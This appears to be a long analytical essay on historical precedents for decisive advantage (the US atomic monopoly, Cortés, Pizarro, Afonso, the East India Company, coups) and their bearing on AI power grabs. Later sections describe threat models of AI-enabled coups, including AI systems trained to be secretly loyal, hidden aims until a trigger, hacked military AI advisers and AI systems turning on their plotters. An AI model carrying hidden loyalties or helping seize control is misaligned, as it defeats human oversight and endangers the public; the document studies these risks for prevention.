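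Trojan's successor, Offtackle, raised the number of targets to 220. An official study estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the bombers carrying atomic weapons would drop them in the right area, and that the air force would lose a third of its strike force in hitting 80 percent of the targets. It concluded that the bombing programme as a whole was not feasible.

### Why the United States did not try to dominate

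American planners expected Soviet armies to answer an atomic attack by overrunning western Europe. They estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise up to 245 divisions, 120 of them available for the west, and several American plans assumed that Allied troops would have to retreat to the Pyrenees. Historians have since argued that many Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but American leaders had to act on the estimates they had. The United States had also cut its own forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, too few to occupy the Soviet Union after bombing it, even if the Soviet government had collapsed.

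Truman did not want to use the bomb again. After Nagasaki he ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his permission, and he told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing another 100,000 people. In 1948, the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs, but he left them with a civilian agency. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) argues that Truman was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century, although politics at home and abroad severely limited what he could do. Those limits mattered as much as his views. The stockpile grew from 2 bombs in 1945 to 841 in 1952, his last full year as president.

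Other people proposed using the monopoly while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country it wasn't firmly allied with have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then in opposition in Britain, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the Soviets should have to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed.

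None of these proposals became policy, and the most public ones came after the monopoly had ended. In a speech in August 1950, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech. A week or so later, the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

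NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, gives the government's fullest answer. It argues that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union unacceptable. It also argues that such an attack was unlikely to work, since a heavy blow would probably not make the Soviet government surrender and Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia.

Preventive war may have attracted so little support before 1949 for a simpler reason. A government that expects its lead to last for many years sees little urgency in fighting to keep it. By the time the Soviet test made the danger obvious, the easiest opportunity to prevent it had passed.

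### The surprise of August 1949

Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman thought it would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Groves did not believe that the Soviet Union could give its scientists the factories and materials they needed. Industry was the main difficulty, as he expected, but the Soviet Union overcame it much faster than he predicted.

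Some of his own scientists made a much better estimate. In June 1945, a group at the project's Chicago laboratory led by James Franck warned that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start.

American intelligence agencies' forecasts were more accurate than Groves's, but they did not improve over time. Steury traces the estimates of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates and its predecessor, and Burr adds an estimate made after the test.

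| Date of estimate | When analysts expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces the estimate that the CIA sent to Truman in July 1948. It called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible" and put the most probable date five years away. The Soviet Union tested a bomb 14 months later. The last estimate came more than three weeks after the test.

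The analysts had good information but did not believe it. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Total American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was extracting uranium, and each month's shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

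This was far more than analysts thought the Soviet Union could mine. They based their figures for Soviet ore on prewar geological surveys, which they trusted over the reports from Bitterfeld. In June 1947 they acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough uranium to run them. Steury points out that most of the analysts were scientists and engineers, who may not have been used to relying on secret sources. The office also had other priorities and devoted none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 to the Soviet bomb.

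The United States quickly detected the first Soviet atomic test. On 3 September 1949, an air force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists analysed this and later samples, and Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September. The detection network had begun routine operation only that spring, so Washington might have missed a Soviet test a year earlier.

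The Soviet leaders were surprised too. They had wanted to keep the test secret because they feared that news of it would make the United States speed up its weapons programme, which it did. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue, and NSC 68 called for an enormous increase in military spending. Burr also thinks that having the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South. A follower that is still far behind may therefore act more freely as soon as it has a few weapons.

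### Whether nuclear superiority helps a country get its way

A country that cannot conquer its rival with atomic bombs might still frighten it into giving way. Truman later claimed that he had done this in 1946 by sending Stalin an ultimatum to withdraw Soviet troops from northern Iran, but historians have found no record of one. During the Berlin blockade, which began in June 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. None of them could carry atomic bombs, and Stalin kept the blockade going for almost 11 months, until the Western airlift had shown that the city could survive without road and rail access. He avoided shooting down the transport planes, perhaps partly because he feared the bomb, but he might have wanted to avoid a war anyway.

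Political scientists who have looked for a wider pattern have reached opposite conclusions. In a 2013 article and their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change its behaviour, for example by giving up territory. About 20 percent of threats by nuclear states succeeded, compared with 32 percent of threats by states without nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons deter attacks but are poor tools for taking things from others. A state that used them to win a border province would ruin the province and provoke international outrage, so its opponent has reason to doubt the threat.

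Matthew Kroenig, also in 2013, studied the 20 crises he found between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 cases. The side with more warheads achieved its main aims in 14 of 26 cases (54 percent), and the side with fewer did so in 4 of 26 (15 percent).

Kroenig's explanation is that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks. In a simplified version, a state that would gain V by winning and lose L in a nuclear war will accept a risk of war up to

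V / (V + L).

If V is 1 for both sides, a state that would lose 9 accepts a risk of up to 10 percent, while a weaker state that would lose 19 accepts only 5 percent and gives way first. But if the weaker state cares more about the dispute, so that its V is 3, it would accept a risk of almost 14 percent and outlast its stronger rival.

Neither set of figures settles the argument. Kroenig's 52 cases are not independent, because each pair of countries appears twice and a crisis with several nuclear powers produces several pairs. Countries with more warheads also tend to have larger economies and armies, and statistical controls can only partly separate these effects in such a small sample. Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but they count only threats that states actually made. If weaker states usually give in to a nuclear power before it threatens them, the remaining threats will be the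 ones most likely to fail.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is more relevant to 1945–1949 than Kroenig's, which cannot cover those years because only one country had the bomb. The American monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe, which also fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion.

### How AI writers use the case

Bostrom discusses the monopoly in *Superintelligence* as a possible chance to set up a singleton. He suggests that the United States could have built bombs as fast as possible and then threatened a first strike against the nuclear industry of any country that tried to catch up. Readers of the book have disagreed about whether this would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and replacing its bombs quickly, before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from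 losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would more likely have driven it to take the rest of Europe.

The second reader is almost certainly right about the stockpile that existed. In 1946 the United States had nine bombs, few crews to drop them and little idea of what to aim at, which would not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. A narrower attack on the Soviet bomb programme would have required knowing where its most important plants were, and as late as 1951 the CIA did not know that the Soviet Union was making its plutonium in a graphite reactor.

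But the stockpile was small partly because the United States did not try very hard to build more bombs. In July 1945 Groves expected to be producing seven a month by December. At that rate, the 400 bombs that planners wanted would have taken 57 months, until late 1950. Twice that rate would have produced them by the middle of 1948, more than a year before the Soviet test. A government set on domination might therefore have had them in time, although it would also have needed the bombers and crews, and would have had to accept the probable loss of western Europe. Because the United States was reluctant to exploit its monopoly, its record is weak evidence about what a ruthless government could have done.

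Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that AI is usually more like the stealth bomber than the atomic bomb. A country without nuclear weapons had only ordinary bombs, whereas a country two years behind in AI would have somewhat worse AI. The nuclear comparison applies, it argues, only if AI improves itself extremely fast after some threshold. This distinction is useful, but it makes the American monopoly sound more powerful than it was, because defeating a country depended on how many bombs the United States could deliver, and that number rose gradually.

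In some ways, the comparison understates what an AI leader could do. The United States had to make plutonium for each bomb and train people to assemble it, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI system onto every suitable computer it controls. A very capable AI system might also have more uses than an atomic bomb, such as finding hidden targets, planning a campaign and helping govern a defeated country. American planners had no good way to do these tasks in 1946, though an AI system would still need robots or people for some of them.

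A state that led in AI would be worse off than the United States under Truman in one important respect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with enormous economic and military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival of similar rank. Truman had to fear for western Europe, but until August 1949 no other country could have answered an American attack with an atomic bomb of its own.

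## How small groups have taken over large states

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, and 28 months later he controlled its most powerful city. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2020) compares this conquest with two others and concludes that a newcomer can take over large parts of the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. However, the United States conquered no one while it was the only country with atomic bombs, even though it also had the world's largest economy.

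Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from Christiano and Grace, that to take over, an actor must either start out as strong as a major country or outgrow the rest of the world for a while. He thinks a moderate edge in technology, experience and diplomacy can be enough if the newcomer's opponents are divided. An AI system might then need only better software for existing weapons, good propaganda and people willing to follow its advice.

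Kokotajlo based the essay on Wikipedia articles and says three history books he read later confirmed it. Much of his account is sound, but it contains errors that affect the argument.

### Mexico and Peru

Cortés sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba. After landing, he disabled his ships so that his men could not go home, and marched inland. In September 1519 he fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and then allied with them. Several thousand of their warriors went with him to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital of about 200,000 people. The emperor Moctezuma let them in that November. Within about a week Cortés had taken him hostage and was giving orders through him.

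This lasted until the following spring, when the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of his. Cortés surprised Narváez near the coast and recruited most of his soldiers. While Cortés was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and Spanish and Aztec accounts disagree about who killed him. The Spaniards fled by night, lost hundreds of men and took refuge in Tlaxcala.

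Cortés spent the next ten months winning over or defeating the cities around Tenochtitlan, and built 13 small warships to control the lake that surrounded it. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The city surrendered in August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire, which was larger than the Aztec one, with even fewer men. He had 168 soldiers when he arrived in 1532, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca. Atahualpa left his main army outside and came with several thousand lightly armed attendants. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed thousands in a few hours and captured Atahualpa without losing a man. They ruled through him for eight months, collected an enormous ransom and executed him anyway. They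 entered Cuzco, the Inca capital, a year after the ambush, with help from peoples who resented Inca rule and from the side that had lost the civil war.

### Afonso in the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo predicted that there would be a third conquest of this kind before he looked for one. He then found Afonso de Albuquerque's. Portugal wanted to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding its most important ports. Afonso usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and his opponents were far richer and more numerous.

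| Target | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf | 1507–1508 | Submitted, but Afonso left after several of his captains deserted |
| Calicut, in India | January 1510 | Defenders drove the Portuguese out |
| Goa, in India | 1510 | Afonso took it, lost it within months and retook it in November |
| Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula | August 1511 | Afonso took it |
| Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea | March 1513 | Defenders drove the Portuguese off |
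| Hormuz | 1515 | Afonso took it |

Afonso never took Aden, which he wanted so he could close the Red Sea to rival traders, and he secured Hormuz only in the year he died. Kokotajlo is therefore wrong to say that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, though Afonso still achieved a remarkable amount with few men.

### How large their advantage was

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. One reader replied by quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux, who puts military technology in the Americas thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia. Devereaux thinks the decisive advantages were mostly old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, and that a Roman legion that crossed the Atlantic would have had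 many of them.

Devereaux is right about open battle, as the ambush at Cajamarca shows. But many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the Aztecs nearly wiped them out. With better weapons, a small force could survive against terrible odds but could not hold a hostile city of 200,000 people.

Afonso's opponents had gunpowder too, and sometimes more cannon than he did. But Devereaux thinks nothing in the region could beat a Portuguese warship at sea. Afonso attacked places his ships could reach, so he had a large advantage in the technology that mattered most to his plan. "Modest" is therefore a poor description of the advantage in any of the three cases.

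Kokotajlo's point about experience is stronger. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Pizarro knew how Cortés had used Moctezuma as a hostage, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of either man.

Kokotajlo contrasts this with Japan, where the Dutch warned the government that American warships were coming before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Japan's ruler stayed well away from the negotiations. The shogun's government fell in 1868 to Japanese rivals who had bought Western weapons, so Kokotajlo is wrong to say that Japan later modernised without a change of regime. Good information may have helped Japan avoid foreign conquest, but it did not keep the incumbents in power.

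### Whether disease explains the conquests

Matthew Barnett, another reader of the AI Impacts essay, thinks the Aztecs and Incas fell mainly because of smallpox and other diseases to which they had no immunity. Some estimates put the eventual death toll at 90 to 95 percent of the Americas' population.

Kokotajlo answers that an empire with 10,000 people for every invader would still have 1,000 for every invader after losing 90 percent of its people. Barnett replies that such a society would be much less than a tenth as strong, because its chain of command collapses and many of the survivors are ill or caring for the sick. He is right about that, but the 90 percent died over many decades and in several epidemics, and the societies invaded in 1519 and 1532 had lost far fewer people by then.

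Disease seems to have helped the Spanish at different stages in Mexico and Peru. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with Narváez's expedition, and struck Tenochtitlan that autumn. By then Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala, captured the emperor Moctezuma, ruled through him and lost the city, so disease cannot explain how he first got into it. It probably helped him return, since it killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population before the siege. In Peru, an epidemic struck before Pizarro invaded. It seems to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

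Kokotajlo once limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading more history. He should probably have kept it for Peru. This would have weakened his argument only slightly, because civil wars and rebellions are common even without epidemics.

His other reply is that no epidemic helped Afonso. This is true, but Afonso mostly took ports from larger states that carried on without them. The Sultanate of Bijapur, which lost Goa in 1510, lasted until 1686. Malacca was itself a small state, and its ruling family survived elsewhere. Afonso's victories show that a small force can beat a much larger one without help from disease, but not that it can bring down an empire.

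### Allies, reinforcements and unfinished conquests

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, and his figures for the final assault imply about 99 percent. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), also emphasises how much of the fighting native warriors did. The Tlaxcalans may have seen Cortés as a useful recruit in a war they had been fighting for decades.

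The Spaniards were just as divided as their opponents, which makes their success more puzzling. Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and won. He attributes this partly to the Spaniards' greater cunning, but numbers must have mattered too, since Spaniards kept arriving for decades while epidemics killed their allies and enemies alike. Tlaxcala, an ally of Cortés, kept some privileges under Spanish rule but lost its independence.

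Kokotajlo also says that the conquerors managed more or less without support from home. The Spanish Crown did send Cortés little, but Narváez's soldiers and later arrivals joined him, so he had about 1,000 men at the end even though he had landed with 500 and lost hundreds. Afonso had much more help from home, since he was a royal governor and Portugal sent a fleet to India almost every year. All three men also gained from claiming to represent a powerful king who might send more soldiers.

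The Spaniards took much longer to establish control than to win. Manco Inca, whom they had made a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for most of a year. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572. In Mexico the Spaniards left many local rulers in place and took over the tribute that people already paid. The last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, did not fall until 1697.

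A newcomer can remove an incumbent long before it can govern. Atahualpa lost his power in an afternoon, 40 years before Spain fully controlled his empire.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked cases to suit his argument. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no comparable Portuguese failure in another Indian Ocean for him to leave out. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors after a talk in 2020, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

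Several large expeditions ended worse than that suggests.

| Expedition | Approximate size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | Maya warriors drove it off, and about half the men died |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | 500 at first | Conquered the Aztec capital |
| Ayllón, south-eastern North America, 1526 | 600 | Colony collapsed within months, and about 150 people returned |
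| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 in the party that went inland | Four survivors reached Mexico City eight years later |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–1533 | 168 at first | Conquered the Inca capital |
| Almagro, Chile, 1535–1537 | 500 Spaniards | Returned with almost nothing |
| Jiménez de Quesada, Colombia, 1536–1538 | 800 | Conquered the Muisca with fewer than 200 survivors |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–1543 | 600 | Conquered nothing, and about half the men died |

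Hernando de Soto failed even though he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and had as much relevant experience as anyone alive. Pizarro had turned back from two earlier expeditions in the 1520s. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese away from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. Francisco de Almeida, who governed Portuguese India before Afonso de Albuquerque, died in 1510 near the Cape of Good Hope in a fight with Khoikhoi herders, who had no guns or ships.

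We cannot learn how often such attempts succeed from a list of successes alone. Suppose 40 expeditions each had a 10 percent chance of conquering a large territory. On average four would succeed, and the chance of at least three successes would be about 78 percent. Someone who searched only for conquests could therefore find three examples, even though about nine in ten expeditions had failed.

One clear case is enough to support Kokotajlo's central claim that small forces occasionally conquer large states, so the failures don't refute it, but they do matter for estimating how likely a similar takeover would be. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that both great American empires fell to the first serious invasion. But the two conquests are not independent evidence, because Pizarro copied Cortés, and both men had the same weapons and faced societies with no previous contact with Europe.

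### Taking over what already exists

Cortés and Pizarro seem to have won so quickly because they invaded empires where officials already collected tribute and people already obeyed a ruler. De Soto also took chiefs hostage, but each ruled a small area, so capturing one gave him little beyond food and porters. In Chile, Almagro went beyond the area the Incas had controlled and found no central government to seize.

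Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. The newcomer offers what game theorists call a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to. A city that hates the Aztecs will not rebel alone, but it may join a rebellion if it expects its neighbours to. Each victory then brings in allies for the next battle.

Recruiting can be far faster than building power. If a force of 500 doubles after each victory, seven victories give it 64,000 people. At the pace Davidson and Binder estimate for an economy run by robots, seven doublings would take about seven years. But recruitment is fragile. If the force has an 80 percent chance of winning each battle, its chance of winning all seven is only about 21 percent. Cortés survived his worst defeat because his Tlaxcalan allies stayed loyal.

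Recruitment may also have an upper limit. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk thought premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people without soon breaking apart. The Mongol Empire, for example, passed 100 million and split in a war of succession.

Taking a ruler hostage works only while people continue to obey him. The Aztecs chose a new emperor once Moctezuma had lost their respect. A modern government is harder to seize this way because authority belongs to an office, and someone else takes over if its holder is captured. Anyone who wants to seize such a government has to win over its army and officials, or at least persuade them not to resist.

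### A company that took over a state

In June 1757, about 3,000 soldiers of the British East India Company faced the Nawab of Bengal's army of about 50,000 at Plassey. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the Nawab's generals. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the battle, and the Company won with about 20 dead. The Company received about £2.5 million, and Clive personally received £234,000. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for the conquest of much of India.

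The East India Company's victory at Plassey is stronger evidence against Barnett's argument than Afonso's capture of ports, because Bengal was a rich state with tens of millions of people and had not been weakened by an epidemic. It is also relevant to Kokotajlo's dispute with Christiano over whether a company could take over a state.

In their 2019 exchange, Christiano argued that a company productive enough to take over by hoarding its technology could take over more easily by selling products. Kokotajlo thought a company that powerful would attract attention, and that governments would nationalise, tax or copy it. Christiano also said that a project with more computing power than all its rivals together would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, so it would be more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo replied that he meant a project with more computing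 power than any single rival.

Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's Industrial Revolution comparison involved whole countries, while his AI scenario involved companies. The equivalent question would be whether a company sent 30 years back in time could take over the country where it landed. It would have superior products, but it would need local workers and suppliers, and the police could arrest its directors. Its best chance would be to gain influence over the government from inside, which is what Kokotajlo has in mind.

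The East India Company's history partly supports both men. The company took over a foreign state by buying the loyalty of people inside it, as Kokotajlo would expect. At home, it remained subject to the British government, although it had many friends in Parliament. Parliament began to regulate it closely in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

### Coups without supporters

Small groups have seized their own states much more often than they have conquered foreign ones. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Their count includes failures, unlike a list of famous conquests, so it gives a success rate of about 50 percent. It leaves out plots abandoned for lack of support.

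Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence by letting a leader replace them with obedient AI systems. The danger is greatest in armies, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

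The head of an AI company could have its internal AI systems train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him, and that generation could train its successors the same way. Some of these systems might eventually control military robots. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims until a particular moment, but such deception is still crude. Hiding it in a major product would take many people's work, but if AI systems did all the research, there might be no employees left to notice.

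A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves. Forethought thinks a leading company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, if each used about as much computing power as a human brain. A company director or president with sole access to them would have far more help with strategy, hacking and propaganda than any opponent.

The report describes four ways to turn these advantages into a coup with military AI:

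| Method | What the plotter needs first |
|---|---|
| Give orders to systems designed to obey one leader | An army that already uses many autonomous weapons, and authority over them |
| Activate secret loyalties | An army that has bought the compromised systems |
| Hack the army's systems | Many autonomous weapons, and much better hacking skills than the defenders have |
| Secretly build a private force | Factories and robots that can work without people |

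The last method is the least plausible because factories are slow to build and hard to hide, though a company might disguise their purpose by building robots for ordinary work and converting them later. The other methods are faster because the plotter only has to take control of weapons the state has already built, as Pizarro took over an empire's existing chain of command.

AI could also help with a conventional coup, even if no robots fight in it. Plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, since few officers want to resist alone. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser for strategy. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the rest of the army supports the coup.

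Davidson and his colleagues worry most about three kinds of plotter: heads of state, senior military officers and heads of AI companies. The first two are already powerful, and AI would make them harder to remove. Only the head of an AI company comes close to being a newcomer, and he would have to get his systems into the army or hack systems supplied by others. A president, by contrast, could order the army to buy systems that obey him.

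### Objections to the coup scenarios

A plotter who replaces people with AI systems has to trust those systems completely. A reader in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* objects that this makes it easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power. The plotter cannot easily use people to supervise them, because most people oppose what he is doing. Forethought accepts that such a coup might last only until the AI systems turned on its leader. The government he overthrew would still have lost power, but a plotter who understood the risk might decide not to try.

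The scenarios also assume AI far better than today's, able to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that replace soldiers. Armies have good reasons to be slow to give AI control of their weapons, including the fear of such a coup. Davidson and his colleagues expect competition with other countries to overcome that caution, especially in a war. They may be right, but an army that kept human crews for most of its weapons would remove the easiest routes to a coup.

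Seizing power would also be harder if several developers had similar systems, as they do now. Rival companies could examine one another's products for secret loyalties and warn the government. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be more dangerous. But competition would do little to restrain a president who controlled the army and could buy from whichever company was most willing to help.

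Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and they want independent auditors to check those systems for hidden loyalties. They accept that a determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but they still expect the safeguards to help, because many people who would seize power if it were easy would not dismantle safeguards to get it. They also want armies to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could control enough of them to stage a coup. This precaution would fail if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their weapons, because the same hidden loyalties could then spread to every weapon.

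## Whether incumbents would notice and respond in time

Auditors can search an AI system for hidden loyalties only if its developer lets them examine it. A foreign government has to judge a rival's AI from outside and can misjudge it badly. The United States had followed Chinese AI for years when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Even so, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

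### What rivals can see

Governments can photograph data centres, track chip purchases and hiring, and test any model a company releases. They usually can't see unreleased models, training methods or experimental results.

Even the visible evidence is ambiguous, because the same chips can do different work. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Analysts could just as easily miss a real increase in research. A company that raised the share of its computing spent on research from 20 to 80 percent would have four times as much computing for research without buying any chips, and its data centres would look the same in satellite images.

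Spies could fill some of the gaps, but an agent who can find out how advanced a rival is can often steal its methods too. The rival therefore has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Spying is probably easier for China at present, because security at American AI companies is lax. Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which can monitor company staff with few legal restrictions. American analysts can study China's many open-weight models, but only after their release.

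Good information is also useless to a government that doesn't believe it. The CIA, for example, doubted its own evidence about the Soviet bomb. For *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a group at OpenAI interviewed senior national security figures, one of whom said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap."

### Models that developers hold back

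OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot used the model for the last five weeks of that period, but neither company had said so. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, but that count leaves out the seven months before the release, when OpenAI had the model and most of the world didn't know how good it was.

Outsiders knew about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because Anthropic announced it, even though most of them couldn't use it. A company that wanted to exploit such a lead in secret would not have announced it. Outsiders also largely depend on companies to disclose how they use AI internally. OpenAI's coding agents had been taking a growing share of its research computing for six months before the company disclosed in July 2026 that the share had grown 100-fold. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that knowledge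 of new models' strengths and weaknesses is mainly inside the companies that build them.

Some laws now narrow this gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets a threshold for training computation, or when they learn that it will, but its rules mainly cover models that developers intend to sell there. Government testers such as Britain's AISI can learn more than either law requires developers to disclose, but they depend largely on developers' cooperation.

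Reporting every three months is reasonable at today's pace. But if software efficiency were doubling every month, a developer's software could become eight times as efficient between reports. The reports also go to governments with authority over the developer, so they may do little to reassure a rival state.

### Why a rising power's promises may not be believed

An incumbent that notices a growing lead could ask the rising power to promise not to abuse it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that such a promise may fail, even when both sides would gain from peace, because nothing forces the rising power to honour it once it has grown stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power create this problem in several kinds of conflict.

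A simple example has two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. A war in the first period settles who gets both prizes. The incumbent's chance of winning a war is q₁ now and q₂ later, and a war costs it c whenever it happens. If it fights now, it can expect

2q₁ − c.

If it waits, the most that the rising power can offer is the whole of the first prize. In the second period the rising power has to offer only as much as the incumbent could get by fighting then, which is q₂ − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

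1 + q₂ − c.

The cost is the same on both sides, so the incumbent fights now if

2q₁ > 1 + q₂.

Suppose the incumbent's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3. It fights, because fighting is worth 1.6 to it and a bargain is worth only 1.3. If its chance falls only to 0.7, it accepts a bargain, because the bargain is then worth 1.7.

The war in the first case is wasteful. If c is 0.1 for each side, the incumbent can expect 1.5 from fighting and the rising power 0.3. A division that gave them 1.6 and 0.4 would be better for both. But the incumbent could get 1.6 only if the rising power gave it the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second. By the second period, the incumbent could expect only 0.2 from a war, so the rising power would have no reason to give it more than that.

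The danger also depends on how long the new balance of power will last. If the second prize is worth ten times the first because the shift is nearly permanent, fighting now is worth 8.8 before costs. Waiting while the chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.7 is worth at most 8. The small decline that led to a bargain in the original example now leads to war. People who expect AI to give somebody lasting dominance should therefore worry about preventive war even if the leader is pulling ahead slowly.

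But the damage from war cancels out only if the incumbent could still credibly threaten to fight later. If a nuclear war would do 10 units of damage to the incumbent, fighting now is worth −8.4, which is worse than giving up both prizes. The incumbent would fight only if it expected the rising power to do something about as bad as a nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that a state in such a race runs a serious risk of war unless its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project or think they can win. They think a project of the required scale probably couldn't be kept secret. The example supports their point about rivals who think they can win, because a state that expects to keep up doesn't expect q₂ to fall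 very far.

If peace holds, the most likely reason may be that incumbents don't recognize the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss the idea of a decisive AI advantage as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. It also describes a Chinese or American attack on a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research as hard to imagine. That could change if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

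A leader could also try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses steps the United States might take, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems' behaviour, and using hardware to keep those systems from having certain abilities. Rivals would still have to verify that no second system with different rules existed, so these steps would work much better alongside inspections than instead of them.

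A government can stop a domestic company without fighting a war. By the same rule, a government that is 99 percent certain to win a confrontation today should act if it expects its chance to fall below 98 percent. But governments are usually much more patient, partly because they like the taxes, jobs and technology that companies provide, and partly because they don't see a successful company as a rival for power.

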